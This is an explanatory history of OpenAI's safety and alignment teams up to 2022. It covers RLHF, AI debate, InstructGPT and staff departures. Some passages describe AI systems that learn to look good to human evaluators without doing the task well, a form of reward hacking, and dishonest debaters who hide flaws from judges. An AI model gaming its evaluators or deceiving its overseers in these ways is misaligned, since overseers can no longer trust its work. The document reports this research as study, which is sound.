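# How OpenAI organised its safety work before 2023, and why it regrouped it into three teams

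## What counted as safety work at OpenAI, and how do we know how it was organised?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory co-chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its mission later centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

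By 2019 the company's leaders expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. In March of that year they created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board. Under this "capped-profit" arrangement (OpenAI, 2019), the first investors could earn back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI released its first commercial product in June 2020, which gave developers access to its text models. It released ChatGPT in November 2022.

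By December 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety staff into three teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Safety Systems dealt with risks from products already in use. Preparedness assessed the catastrophic risks that the next, more powerful models might pose. Superalignment researched how to control future systems more capable than humans. Before 2023 the company had no such division, and several groups with overlapping names did the work.

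### Three kinds of work under one word

When it announced its for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI named three ways AGI could go wrong: machines might pursue goals that their operators had specified badly, malicious people might subvert systems already in use, or the economy might grow out of control without improving human lives. Years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sorted the dangers in much the same way, under the headings misaligned AI, human misuse and societal disruption, each of which calls for a different kind of work.

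Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton (2022), then an employee, wrote that the company had teams for two kinds of alignment research. "Practical alignment" meant making the models that customers were already using behave as intended. "Scalable alignment" meant finding methods for models whose work humans can no longer check unaided. The technique most closely associated with alignment research at OpenAI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of a model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second model is trained to predict those preferences, and the first is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

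Misuse prevention aims to stop people from using a working system for harmful purposes, such as fraud or propaganda. The model may do exactly what its user intends, and the problem is the user's intention. Much of this work resembles what social media companies call "trust and safety": writing rules for customers, watching for abuse, and closing accounts.

Policy research is about how AI affects society and who should govern AI. At OpenAI it also covered the company's own conduct, including when and how widely to release a model.

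In 2019 OpenAI formally used the word "safety" only for the first of these. It described a staff of around 100 working in three areas: capabilities (advancing what AI systems can do), safety (ensuring that those systems "are aligned with human values") and policy (ensuring appropriate governance for them). None covered the abuse of products, because the company, as it said in the same announcement, was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products. It hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. Irpan (2020), an outside observer, also described safety and policy as separate teams in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which listed the for-profit side's teams as robotics, Dota 2 (a video game that OpenAI's systems learned to play), language, safety and policy. He could not work out what the nonprofit's own "policy initiatives" were if the policy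 team was in the for-profit company.

By the end of 2023, "safety" covered much more work at OpenAI than it had earlier. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a US Senate forum that his team's work on catastrophic risk was one part of a wider approach to safety and alignment. The rest, he said, included work on bias, misuse and hallucination (a model's confident false statements), public input into how AI should behave, better alignment methods, and security. It also included red teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it cause harm, and system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes with a model to report its risks, tests and safeguards. Figures for "safety staff" in 2019 and 2023 therefore measure different things, however the company counted them.

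### One product, three jobs

The 2020 text service shows how the kinds of work divide in practice. OpenAI called it the API, short for application programming interface, which lets one program use another. A developer sent it text, and a model from the GPT-3 family returned a continuation intended to match the text's pattern. Developers could use the same model in a search tool, a tutoring program or a game.

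Misuse came first in the company's own explanation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of publishing the model: revenue to pay for research, the difficulty for smaller firms of running so large a model themselves, and control over how the model was used. The company had at first held back the full version of its predecessor, GPT-2, because it feared malicious uses, which nobody can prevent once a model is public. With the API, it could cut a customer off. Every proposed application had to pass a "production review" before it went live, in which staff asked how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with abuse. The company ended access for uses such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

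Open-endedness mattered most in these reviews. A website where any visitor could generate unlimited text from any prompt would have been a hard case. A tool that drafted short replies for a support worker would have been easier, because the worker read each reply before sending it and the tool limited both length and topic. The reviewers worked on how the model was used, which didn't require changing the model itself.

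The same service also presented a problem for alignment researchers. A model trained only to continue text does not reliably follow instructions, and may respond to a request by writing more requests like it. The remedy is to train the model further on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI already offered customers a version of this in 2020, letting them improve the model's performance on a task with feedback from users or hired labellers. InstructGPT, which Hilton listed among the company's alignment research, applied the idea to the general model.

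The remaining questions belonged to policy research. OpenAI acknowledged that its models' biases would show up in the text they produced, and said that it was doing its own research on fairness and representation. It also opened the models to a few outside academics, including researchers at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Tens of thousands of people had applied for this access by September 2020. Such work helps a company decide what to disclose about a model and how fast to widen access, though it does little to stop a particular spammer.

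These jobs overlap. If a customer asks for text abusing an ethnic group, the case looks like misuse; if the model produces the same text unprompted, it looks like a failure of alignment. The same filter may catch both. OpenAI's 2020 announcement was signed on behalf of the company by three executives and managers, Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder. It is good evidence of what the tasks were but poor evidence of how teams were organised, because OpenAI did not state in it which staff did what.

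### Research staff and applied staff

A second division, between research and applied staff, cut across the first. Research staff train models, run experiments and write papers. Applied staff turn the models into products, sell them and deal with customers. Before 2020 the distinction hardly arose, because OpenAI had nothing to sell. Afterwards, both groups did safety work. In an August 2022 post, Hilton wrote that researchers made up around half of the organisation, and he counted alignment and policy research among their work. He also named an Applied Safety team and a Trust and Safety team. Neither appears in his breakdown of researchers, and their names suggest they were on the applied side.

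Alignment researchers published, so outsiders can follow much of their work. The staff who reviewed customers' applications made decisions, wrote rules and closed accounts, but outsiders saw little of this. A history that relies on papers will therefore make the research side look larger than it was.

Safety and commercial work did share some people and problems. Practical alignment was research on models in commercial use. Before heading Safety Systems, Lilian Weng built the company's first Applied Research team, according to her farewell post, quoted in VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*. In its organisational update of 29 December, OpenAI (2020) also put Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships together, to place "greater focus on the integration of research, product, and safety". Altman described making AI safer as a key part of her new role.

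People still disagree about whether safety work gains from such integration, even though the original arrangement has ended. In 2026 OpenAI moved safety work inside its research organisation. The Next Web reported that Mark Chen, the executive behind the move, argued that safety staff would have a part in decisions about a model from the start, instead of serving as a last check before launch. It also reported critics' reply that a team which reports to the research leadership has less independence and less power to delay a product. The answer depends on what safety staff most need. They belong close to the researchers if they most need early knowledge of a model and influence on its training, but they need a separate reporting line to the top if they most need the ability to refuse. An organisation chart would show which of these OpenAI had chosen in a given year, but the company published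 no full one for the period before 2023.

### The evidence and its limits

Posts by serving employees are the most direct substitute. Hilton's is the fullest for 2022. Unusually, Altman and Murati, then chief executive and chief technology officer, reviewed a draft, as did colleagues who knew the work well, including Jan Leike, who led alignment research. Hilton stated that the choice to write it and the views in it were his own. Management review probably makes the post more reliable on plain facts, such as which teams existed, and less reliable on the leadership's motives. Hilton also made points that were unflattering to the company, writing that most of its researchers worked on capabilities and that it should put more into alignment. An employee has little reason to invent such things when his employer is reviewing the post.

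In March 2026 Hilton added a note to the post saying that many of its claims no longer held and that he had dropped many of its opinions. He also warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". He referred readers to his own May 2024 assessment of whether the claims were accurate when he made them, and said he still roughly endorsed it. The post remains usable as a description of the teams in a single month.

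Company announcements give firm dates and official names but omit a great deal. The December 2020 update is typical. OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project, and included warm statements from him and Altman. It did not name the colleagues, explain any disagreement, or say who would take over their work. It promised a "few organizational changes" but described only Murati's promotion.

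Author lists of research papers can serve as rough team rosters. Hilton identified the seven people who had formed the main alignment group at the end of 2020 by pointing to the names on a paper about training models to summarise text. Using a list this way requires knowing which authors belonged to the team, because a paper may credit advisers and engineers from elsewhere. It also leaves out colleagues who were working on something else. Which papers exist also depended on what the company let people publish. Miles Brundage worked on policy there for more than six years and left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he complained of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. If the limits tightened over time, the earlier papers are the better guide to what the policy staff were doing.

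Farewell notes often include details that announcements leave out, such as who founded a team, what it was called earlier, and when somebody changed jobs. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage described his last job as advising the company's executives and board on AGI readiness, which is more exact than most press descriptions. But former staff did not always write freely. Willison (2024) reproduced the findings of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen an exit agreement that barred people for life from criticising OpenAI and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars. After her reporting, OpenAI released some of them by email, but it is uncertain how many. Because few had confirmed their release, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) proposed that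 former employees publicly declare whether they are free to speak. The absence of criticism in a note from those years is therefore not evidence that its writer had none.

Second-hand versions of these notes add errors. VOI, an Indonesian news site, called Weng a "main security researcher" in its English headline, but she had run a safety team, and OpenAI had separate groups for safety and security.

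Press reports and books can reveal what the official account leaves out, but they usually rely on anonymous sources, so the reader cannot tell whether a source belonged to the team in question or heard about it secondhand. TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) presented the three new teams as replacements for the trust and safety division, whose head, Dave Willner, had stepped down in July. The article relayed a report by the news site The Information. OpenAI's own account described three teams with three subjects. The report may well be right about Willner's post, but as a description of the whole change it fits badly with evidence from the year before, when Hilton named Alignment and Trust and Safety as separate teams. A group for research on superhuman systems is unlikely to have come out of the department that dealt with spam.

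### Changing names

Team names are an unreliable guide to how the work was organised. The alignment group was called Reflection in 2020, and Hilton knew it as Alignment two years later. In 2019 "safety" was one of three main areas, and it covered only alignment and excluded policy. In 2022 "the safety team" could have meant Alignment, Applied Safety, or Trust and Safety. The three teams of 2023 were not a complete list either, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also assigned tasks to Security, Policy Research and a team called Trustworthy AI.

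Job titles at OpenAI changed along with the teams. When Johannes Heidecke, head of Safety Systems, left in 2026, Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI was always leaving. But the predecessors it listed had led different groups. Leike had run Superalignment, which dissolved when he left in May 2024, and Brundage had run AGI readiness. The board member Zico Kolter described the current teams that same year, during the court battle between Musk and Altman. According to TechYes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he listed Safety Systems, Preparedness, an alignment team, a model policy team and others that carried out investigations, and said that other teams had taken on some of the dissolved groups' research. That list may soon have gone out of date. AInauten's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had broken up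 Preparedness and divided its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, among existing teams.

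## Who ran safety research before the departures of late 2020?

Dario Amodei built up OpenAI's technical safety research, and Paul Christiano led the part of it that later became the alignment team. Amodei came from Google Brain, Google's deep learning laboratory, in mid-2016. OpenAI's staff announcement that August described him as a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents in machine learning systems. According to outsiders' later summaries of his LinkedIn profile, he led the safety team from 2016 to 2018 and then directed research for the whole company. Christiano joined in 2017. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021.

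Geoffrey Irving, one of the team's researchers, left the clearest picture of it between those dates. Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides for a talk that April, drew part of the organisation chart. Its top level had the three branches that the company had announced a month earlier (capabilities, safety and policy). Under safety he listed four sub-teams:

- Reflection worked on learning what people want by asking them questions. It aimed at answers that they would still endorse after thinking them over.
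- Clarity tried to interpret what goes on inside neural networks.
- Robustness studied what can go wrong even when a system trains on the right objective, such as a disaster during training or bad behaviour on unusual inputs.
- Foresight studied how neural networks change as they grow, to help predict whether and when AGI might arrive.

In a 2022 post, Hilton named Chris Olah as the leader of interpretability research, so Clarity was almost certainly Olah's group. Irving drew the chart twenty months before the departures and labelled it partial. According to Hilton, Reflection still had its name at the end of 2020, but it is uncertain whether the other three did.

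### Learning from human judgments

Reflection's work began with the problem that some goals are hard to express as a number. Researchers usually train an agent (a program that acts in some environment) by giving it a numerical reward, and the agent learns whatever raises that number. This works for a video game with a score, but Irving wanted AGI to be moral, honest and corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it, and he noted that nobody had a satisfactory formal definition of any of these.

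In June 2017, Christiano, Amodei, Tom Brown, Jan Leike and others published the method now known as RLHF, which trains agents on goals that are hard to specify. In one early test, they taught a simulated agent to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise. The agent started by moving more or less at random. A person picked the better of two short clips of its movements, and a model learned to predict such choices and scored the agent's movements accordingly. The agent then practised to raise its score until the next comparison. The judges needed no expertise and gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method also worked on Atari games and simulated robots, although the agent never saw the true reward.

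By 2020 the group had applied the method to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose author list Hilton used as the Reflection team's roster, they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, again from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Readers preferred its summaries to those the posters had written and to those from much larger models that had only learned to imitate human examples.

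The weak point is the person who judges the system's behaviour. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues recalled an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat clip shown to the human evaluator. They compared the problem to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers. Irving made the same point with a graph in which the reward a person predicts and the reward the system earns stay close up to human level. Past that level they may diverge, and further training then makes the system better at appearing to do well.

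### Debate between AI systems

The team's answer was to have AI systems help with the judging. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The agents are given a question and take turns making short statements, 20 to 100 in total in Irving's later version. The judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The winner gets one point and the loser loses one. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

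The authors supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice is right if she has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she has an answer x₃, and so on until the judge applies a final check R:

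∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … R(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The judge sees only one of what may be an enormous number of possible debates. If both sides play perfectly, one is enough, because Bob would have made any reply that refuted Alice. A debate of n turns can settle problems on the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by difficulty. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

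The Reflection team also studied a related method, amplification, in which a person scores the answer to a hard question using an AI's answers to simpler sub-questions. In theory, it can answer the same class of questions.

Irving acknowledged that real judges are not algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly. He believed that debate would get nowhere or end in disaster if the judge was too weak, but that above some threshold of judge strength it could align agents much more capable than the judge. He called this belief "mostly an educated guess" and suspected that humans were close to the threshold. To measure how close they were, he suggested paying debaters more for a successful lie than for successful honesty, and raising the bonus until honesty lost.

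Short debates also had trouble with ordinary statistics. To defend a figure for the average height of a human being by splitting the world's population in half again and again, debaters would need about log₂(7 × 10⁹), or 33, steps. Irving's fix was to add chance. Alice names a height a, the system picks a random person of height X, and she loses (a − X)² points. If μ is the true average, her expected loss is

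E[(a − X)²] = Var(X) + (a − μ)²

She cannot change the first term, the spread of heights, so she does best by naming μ. He had no similar fix for claims based on experience, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

OpenAI described its first debate experiments as preliminary when it announced the idea. In the second half of 2019 the team tested debate with people in place of machines, since the method depends on how human judges behave. Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving ran the tests as a group called Reflection-Humans. Two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one of them honestly, and a judge who didn't understand it had to choose. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at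 most ten minutes.

In the first debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the discussion away from weak points. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right answer. The team then made the debaters choose one disputed claim in each round and argue only about that. But a 250-character statement is ambiguous, so a liar could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The researchers therefore let each debater cross-examine several copies of the opponent who could not confer, much as detectives question suspects in separate rooms. With human players, teams of two could stand in for the copies. A liar now had to settle every detail in advance or risk contradictory answers. The team thought this helped in practice, and it proved that in theory cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE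 to a larger class, NEXP.

When Barnes and colleagues wrote up the work, they had not solved one problem. A dishonest debater could make an argument too large for either side to understand and hide a small flaw in it. If the honest debater couldn't find the flaw, the argument counted as sound under the rules. Irving had described the same difficulty in April, with an example in which Alice says that there are no black swans because Bob would otherwise have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is good at searching, and the judge may be unable to tell whether he is.

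### Safety researchers and larger models

Irving's chart placed the study of scaling inside the safety team, and the two were connected by much more than forecasting. When Amodei left, OpenAI credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research together with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao (2025) traced much of the company's later success to safety work, listing RLHF, code generation and scaling laws as projects that had begun as AI safety research. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of its training data, the computing power used to train it, and its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

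According to Hao, Amodei wanted a richer setting for human feedback after the backflip experiment and saw a possible one in Alec Radford's first GPT model, but the model was too weak. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he needed one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". He and Radford began working together, and safety researchers trained a series of larger models that ended with GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large. Some colleagues doubted that this would work, and others argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and more predictable. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman supported Amodei, and GPT-3 came out at 175 billion parameters.

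Amodei argued that safety researchers should build the largest models partly because they needed a capable model to test. He also wanted time to make such a model safe. OpenAI had worried about misuse when it held back the full GPT-2, and a larger model would be more dangerous. He concluded that the company should scale up as fast as possible and delay the release, so that it could do the safety work while competitors were still behind.

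A lead of this kind depends on rivals not knowing how to follow, and the same researchers published their method in the scaling laws paper of January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper of May. Customers could use the model from June. According to Hao, DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3. Researchers at Google and Facebook asked their leaders to do the same, but the leaders held off until ChatGPT. Her reporting weakens the claim that somebody else would soon have built GPT-3 anyway. It also suggests that publication had less effect in its first two years than its critics have feared.

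Christiano gave his view in a 2022 comment on Hilton's post. Many colleagues had argued that if developers went slowly while chips improved, creating a "hardware overhang", whoever finally built AGI could scale it up suddenly, with disruptive results, so it was safer to build it while hardware was still expensive. Christiano thought this effect was real and outweighed the direct research that safety specialists would have done with the extra time. He still thought the case for acceleration was wrong, partly because faster progress had left the safety community less time to grow, and he suspected motivated reasoning behind it. He wrote that OpenAI had brought advanced AI closer and "did not adequately consider" the downside of doing so. Safety-minded staff had objected to several of the decisions that sped up progress, and he connected those disputes with many departures, though not directly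 with his own. He also thought the company's critics exaggerated the harm it had done so far.

He had led alignment research at the organisation he was criticising. In September 2026 he joined the board of its nonprofit, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported.

### The quarrel with Altman

The dispute that split the company was about trust as well as speed. According to Hao, Amodei and the colleagues who left with him disagreed fundamentally with Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI might devastate civilisation. She wrote that Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the company's deal with Microsoft, and to his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, so that they discovered too late that he had misled them. Such behaviour might have passed for sharp practice in an ordinary executive, but Amodei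 thought it immoral in someone who might decide humanity's future. Some of those most worried about catastrophe came to feel that Altman had used their research for ends they opposed.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the New Yorker that drew on more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes. According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, the notes show that Amodei had argued for the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Preserving this commitment was his chief safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but as the deal closed he learned that Microsoft could veto any such merger. According to Hilton's post, every investor had signed papers that put OpenAI's mission above profit. Both statements can be true, because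 a veto over one kind of merger does not oblige a company to make money, but the veto would still have let Microsoft block the step that Amodei cared about most.

Elsewhere in the notes, Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the reporters, who described the staff memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". That description also covers memos by Sutskever, who left OpenAI years after Amodei. Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety.

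Amodei's notes from the time are better evidence of what he thought than recollections would be, but they give only one side of the dispute, and he now runs a direct competitor. Hao's account agrees with the notes about Microsoft, but this is weak corroboration because her account of the dispute closely follows Amodei's view. Her book also complicates his side of the dispute over speed, since it shows that he himself insisted on the largest possible GPT-3.

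OpenAI said almost nothing about this in public. It came closest to giving a reason in its announcement of 29 December 2020, when it said that the new project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Amodei had told staff earlier that month that "we share the same goal".

### Who left, and what remained

OpenAI had not named the colleagues who went with Amodei, so outsiders worked out the list from tweets and LinkedIn profiles. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion that began with the announcement, readers named eleven others who left that winter. Nine of them joined Anthropic, the company the Amodeis announced in 2021: Daniela Amodei (Dario's sister), Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. The other two were Christiano and Jacob Jackson, who had his own project. The table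 lists the roles previously held by the most senior people who joined Anthropic. A commenter on Hilton's post compiled several of the entries and warned readers not to rely on them too heavily.

| Person | Function at OpenAI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research; earlier, head of the safety team | OpenAI's announcement; LinkedIn |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy, overseeing both teams | LinkedIn, as the commenter read it |
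| Chris Olah | Leader of interpretability research | Hilton's post |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | The commenter's list |
| Tom Brown | Leader of the engineering of GPT-3 | The commenter's list |
| Sam McCandlish | Builder of the scaling-laws team | The commenter's belief |

If the entry for Daniela Amodei is right, the safety and policy branches lost their shared executive the same winter that research lost its vice-president. Some areas of safety lost more than others. Hilton wrote that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's team stayed, but most of those who did moved to other work. The people behind the scaling laws, a subject Irving had placed under Foresight, went to Anthropic.

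The departures affected the Reflection team less. Hilton counted seven members at the end of 2020, of whom four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none was at Anthropic. He gave these figures to correct a belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that the count was literally true but would mislead readers. As he understood it, though he said he might be wrong, a substantial number of people had worked at OpenAI because they cared about safety, and a count of one team of seven would miss nearly all of them. Many were engineers or had other jobs outside the safety team. These people had strong disagreements with the leadership, mostly about safety. Amodei took a large share of the engineering and research talent with him, and others worried about safety left around the same time for other organisations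 or their own projects.

Hilton did not dispute the particulars. He added a sentence to his post saying that the figure was not meant to fully describe the split, which was more complicated than he could explain there. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he mainly regretted bringing up the split at all. He had wanted to show that OpenAI kept its capacity for alignment research, and he could have done so without mentioning Anthropic.

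Hilton's figure shows that the alignment group survived with more than half its members, but Habryka's objection was about the influence of safety-minded people across the company, which no roster can measure. The commenter who compiled the list of departures made the related point that the losses look heavier if people are weighted by seniority.

The Reflection team survived but lost its leader, Christiano, who announced in January 2021 that he was leaving. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problems. Readers of the discussion thread wondered what alignment research was left at OpenAI. One of them soon reported that Jan Leike, Christiano's co-author on the 2017 paper, had joined the company to lead that research.

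## How was alignment research organised in 2021 and 2022?

Jan Leike took over the Reflection team, later known as Alignment, from Christiano in early 2021, though the exact month is uncertain. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, the podcast host Filan (2023) said Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he left at the start of that year and that Leike then took charge. At DeepMind, Leike had worked on RLHF and on recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, and he brought both to OpenAI.

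The team had probably begun to divide before he came. According to Christiano, its work on summarising text had made RLHF good enough to seem ready for products, and some members started applying it to them. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team. Others began to study tasks that people could do only with AI help.

Leike told Filan that the alignment team had two parts in 2022, one for practical alignment of current models and one for scalable alignment of models whose work humans could not check. The practical part spent much of its time on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Hilton wrote in 2022 that these were separate teams that cooperated closely. The difference matters little, since that year's InstructGPT paper lists Lowe and Leike as leaders of a single Alignment team.

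Summarising shows the difference between work that people can easily judge and work that they need help to judge. A person can read a news article and judge a model's summary of it in a few minutes, but fairly judging a summary of a whole book takes many hours without a machine's help, and the person may approve a bad one. Researchers chose to work on books because they expected the same difficulty with scientific papers and large computer programs.

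Hilton wrote that OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing and resources but left most choices of research direction to the researchers. The person in charge therefore had a lot of influence on the agenda, and Leike says on his web page that he developed OpenAI's approach to alignment research.

### Thirty alignment researchers, or ten?

Hilton's post, which Altman, Murati and Leike saw in draft, is the best snapshot of staff numbers in this period. He sorted OpenAI's researchers loosely into three groups and said they made up around half the organisation. That implies a company of about 290 people, the figure behind the last column below.

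| Work | Researchers | Share of researchers | Rough share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 100 | 69% | 34% |
| Alignment | 30 | 21% | 10% |
| Policy | 15 | 10% | 5% |

OpenAI therefore had more than three capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher. Hilton told a reader that the thirty were people on projects such as InstructGPT, book summaries, models that criticise their own outputs, and WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web. He had left out applied staff, including those who worked on reducing bias in products. He counted people by type of project, so the figure may include people from several teams. Reflection had seven members at the end of 2020, which suggests that the number of people on alignment grew roughly fourfold in under two years, but the earlier figure covered only one team and excluded interpretability.

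Habryka, who had also objected to Hilton's account of the 2020 departures, estimated the real safety effort at the equivalent of around ten full-time staff, "maybe a bit less". He counted a person as half if they spent half the week on work that a capabilities researcher would have done anyway. He also reclassified WebGPT and InstructGPT as almost wholly capabilities work. He had no inside figures and said that he might be wrong about the total.

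*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the scalable alignment team at about seven people. That is close to Habryka's total, but the two counts cover different people, because Hilton regarded WebGPT as research towards scalable methods and Habryka did not. Neither critic disputed that about thirty people worked on the projects Hilton listed, but they disagreed with him about which of those projects would make a dangerous future system safer. InstructGPT was the largest project in dispute.

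### How InstructGPT worked

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described GPT-3 as misaligned because it was trained to predict the next word on a web page, not to follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They corrected this misalignment in three steps.

First, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they recognised harmful text, and had them write good answers to requests. The contractors made up most of these requests, and the rest came from customers trying out early versions of the model on OpenAI's test page. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using about 13,000 requests.

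In the second step, the researchers built a model of human preferences. A contractor saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each one yielded many comparisons. A separate model with six billion parameters learned to give every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each pair, its training reduced the quantity

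loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where y_w is the answer that the contractor preferred and y_l the other one. If the model scores the preferred answer two points higher, σ is 0.88 and the loss is small, about 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher, the loss is about 2.13. Over 33,000 prompts, the scores came to match the contractors' choices.

The third step was reinforcement learning against these scores, on 31,000 further prompts, all from customers, and with no new human labels. Left alone, this process finds odd answers that score well without being good. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its imitation-trained starting point, so that it maximised

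r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, π₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This training made the model worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called that loss an "alignment tax" and recovered much of it by mixing in ordinary web text, like that used in GPT-3's original training.

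Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 received worked examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

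This comparison measures which answers people prefer to the kinds of request OpenAI's customers sent. The small model contained less knowledge than the large one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often prompt common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their size. The test requests might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with requests written for GPT-3, and the results changed little. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences as those who had supplied it.

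The safety gains were uneven. In tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the models invented facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Compared with GPT-3, they produced about a quarter less toxic text when told to be respectful, no less without that instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. Measures of bias did not improve. The models could also answer a question as if its false premise were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model gave several possible reasons.

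The models were already in general use when the paper appeared in March. In January, OpenAI had announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that they were now the default on its API, and had presented them as a product of its alignment research.

### Was it safety research or product work?

Habryka considered InstructGPT "almost fully capabilities research", with a few safety lessons. The paper offers some support for his view. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks, an argument that could also be made on purely commercial grounds. In training, they prioritised helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, and left deciding when a model should refuse to later work. They thought perhaps the model's greatest limitation was its readiness to follow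 harmful instructions, and acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse.

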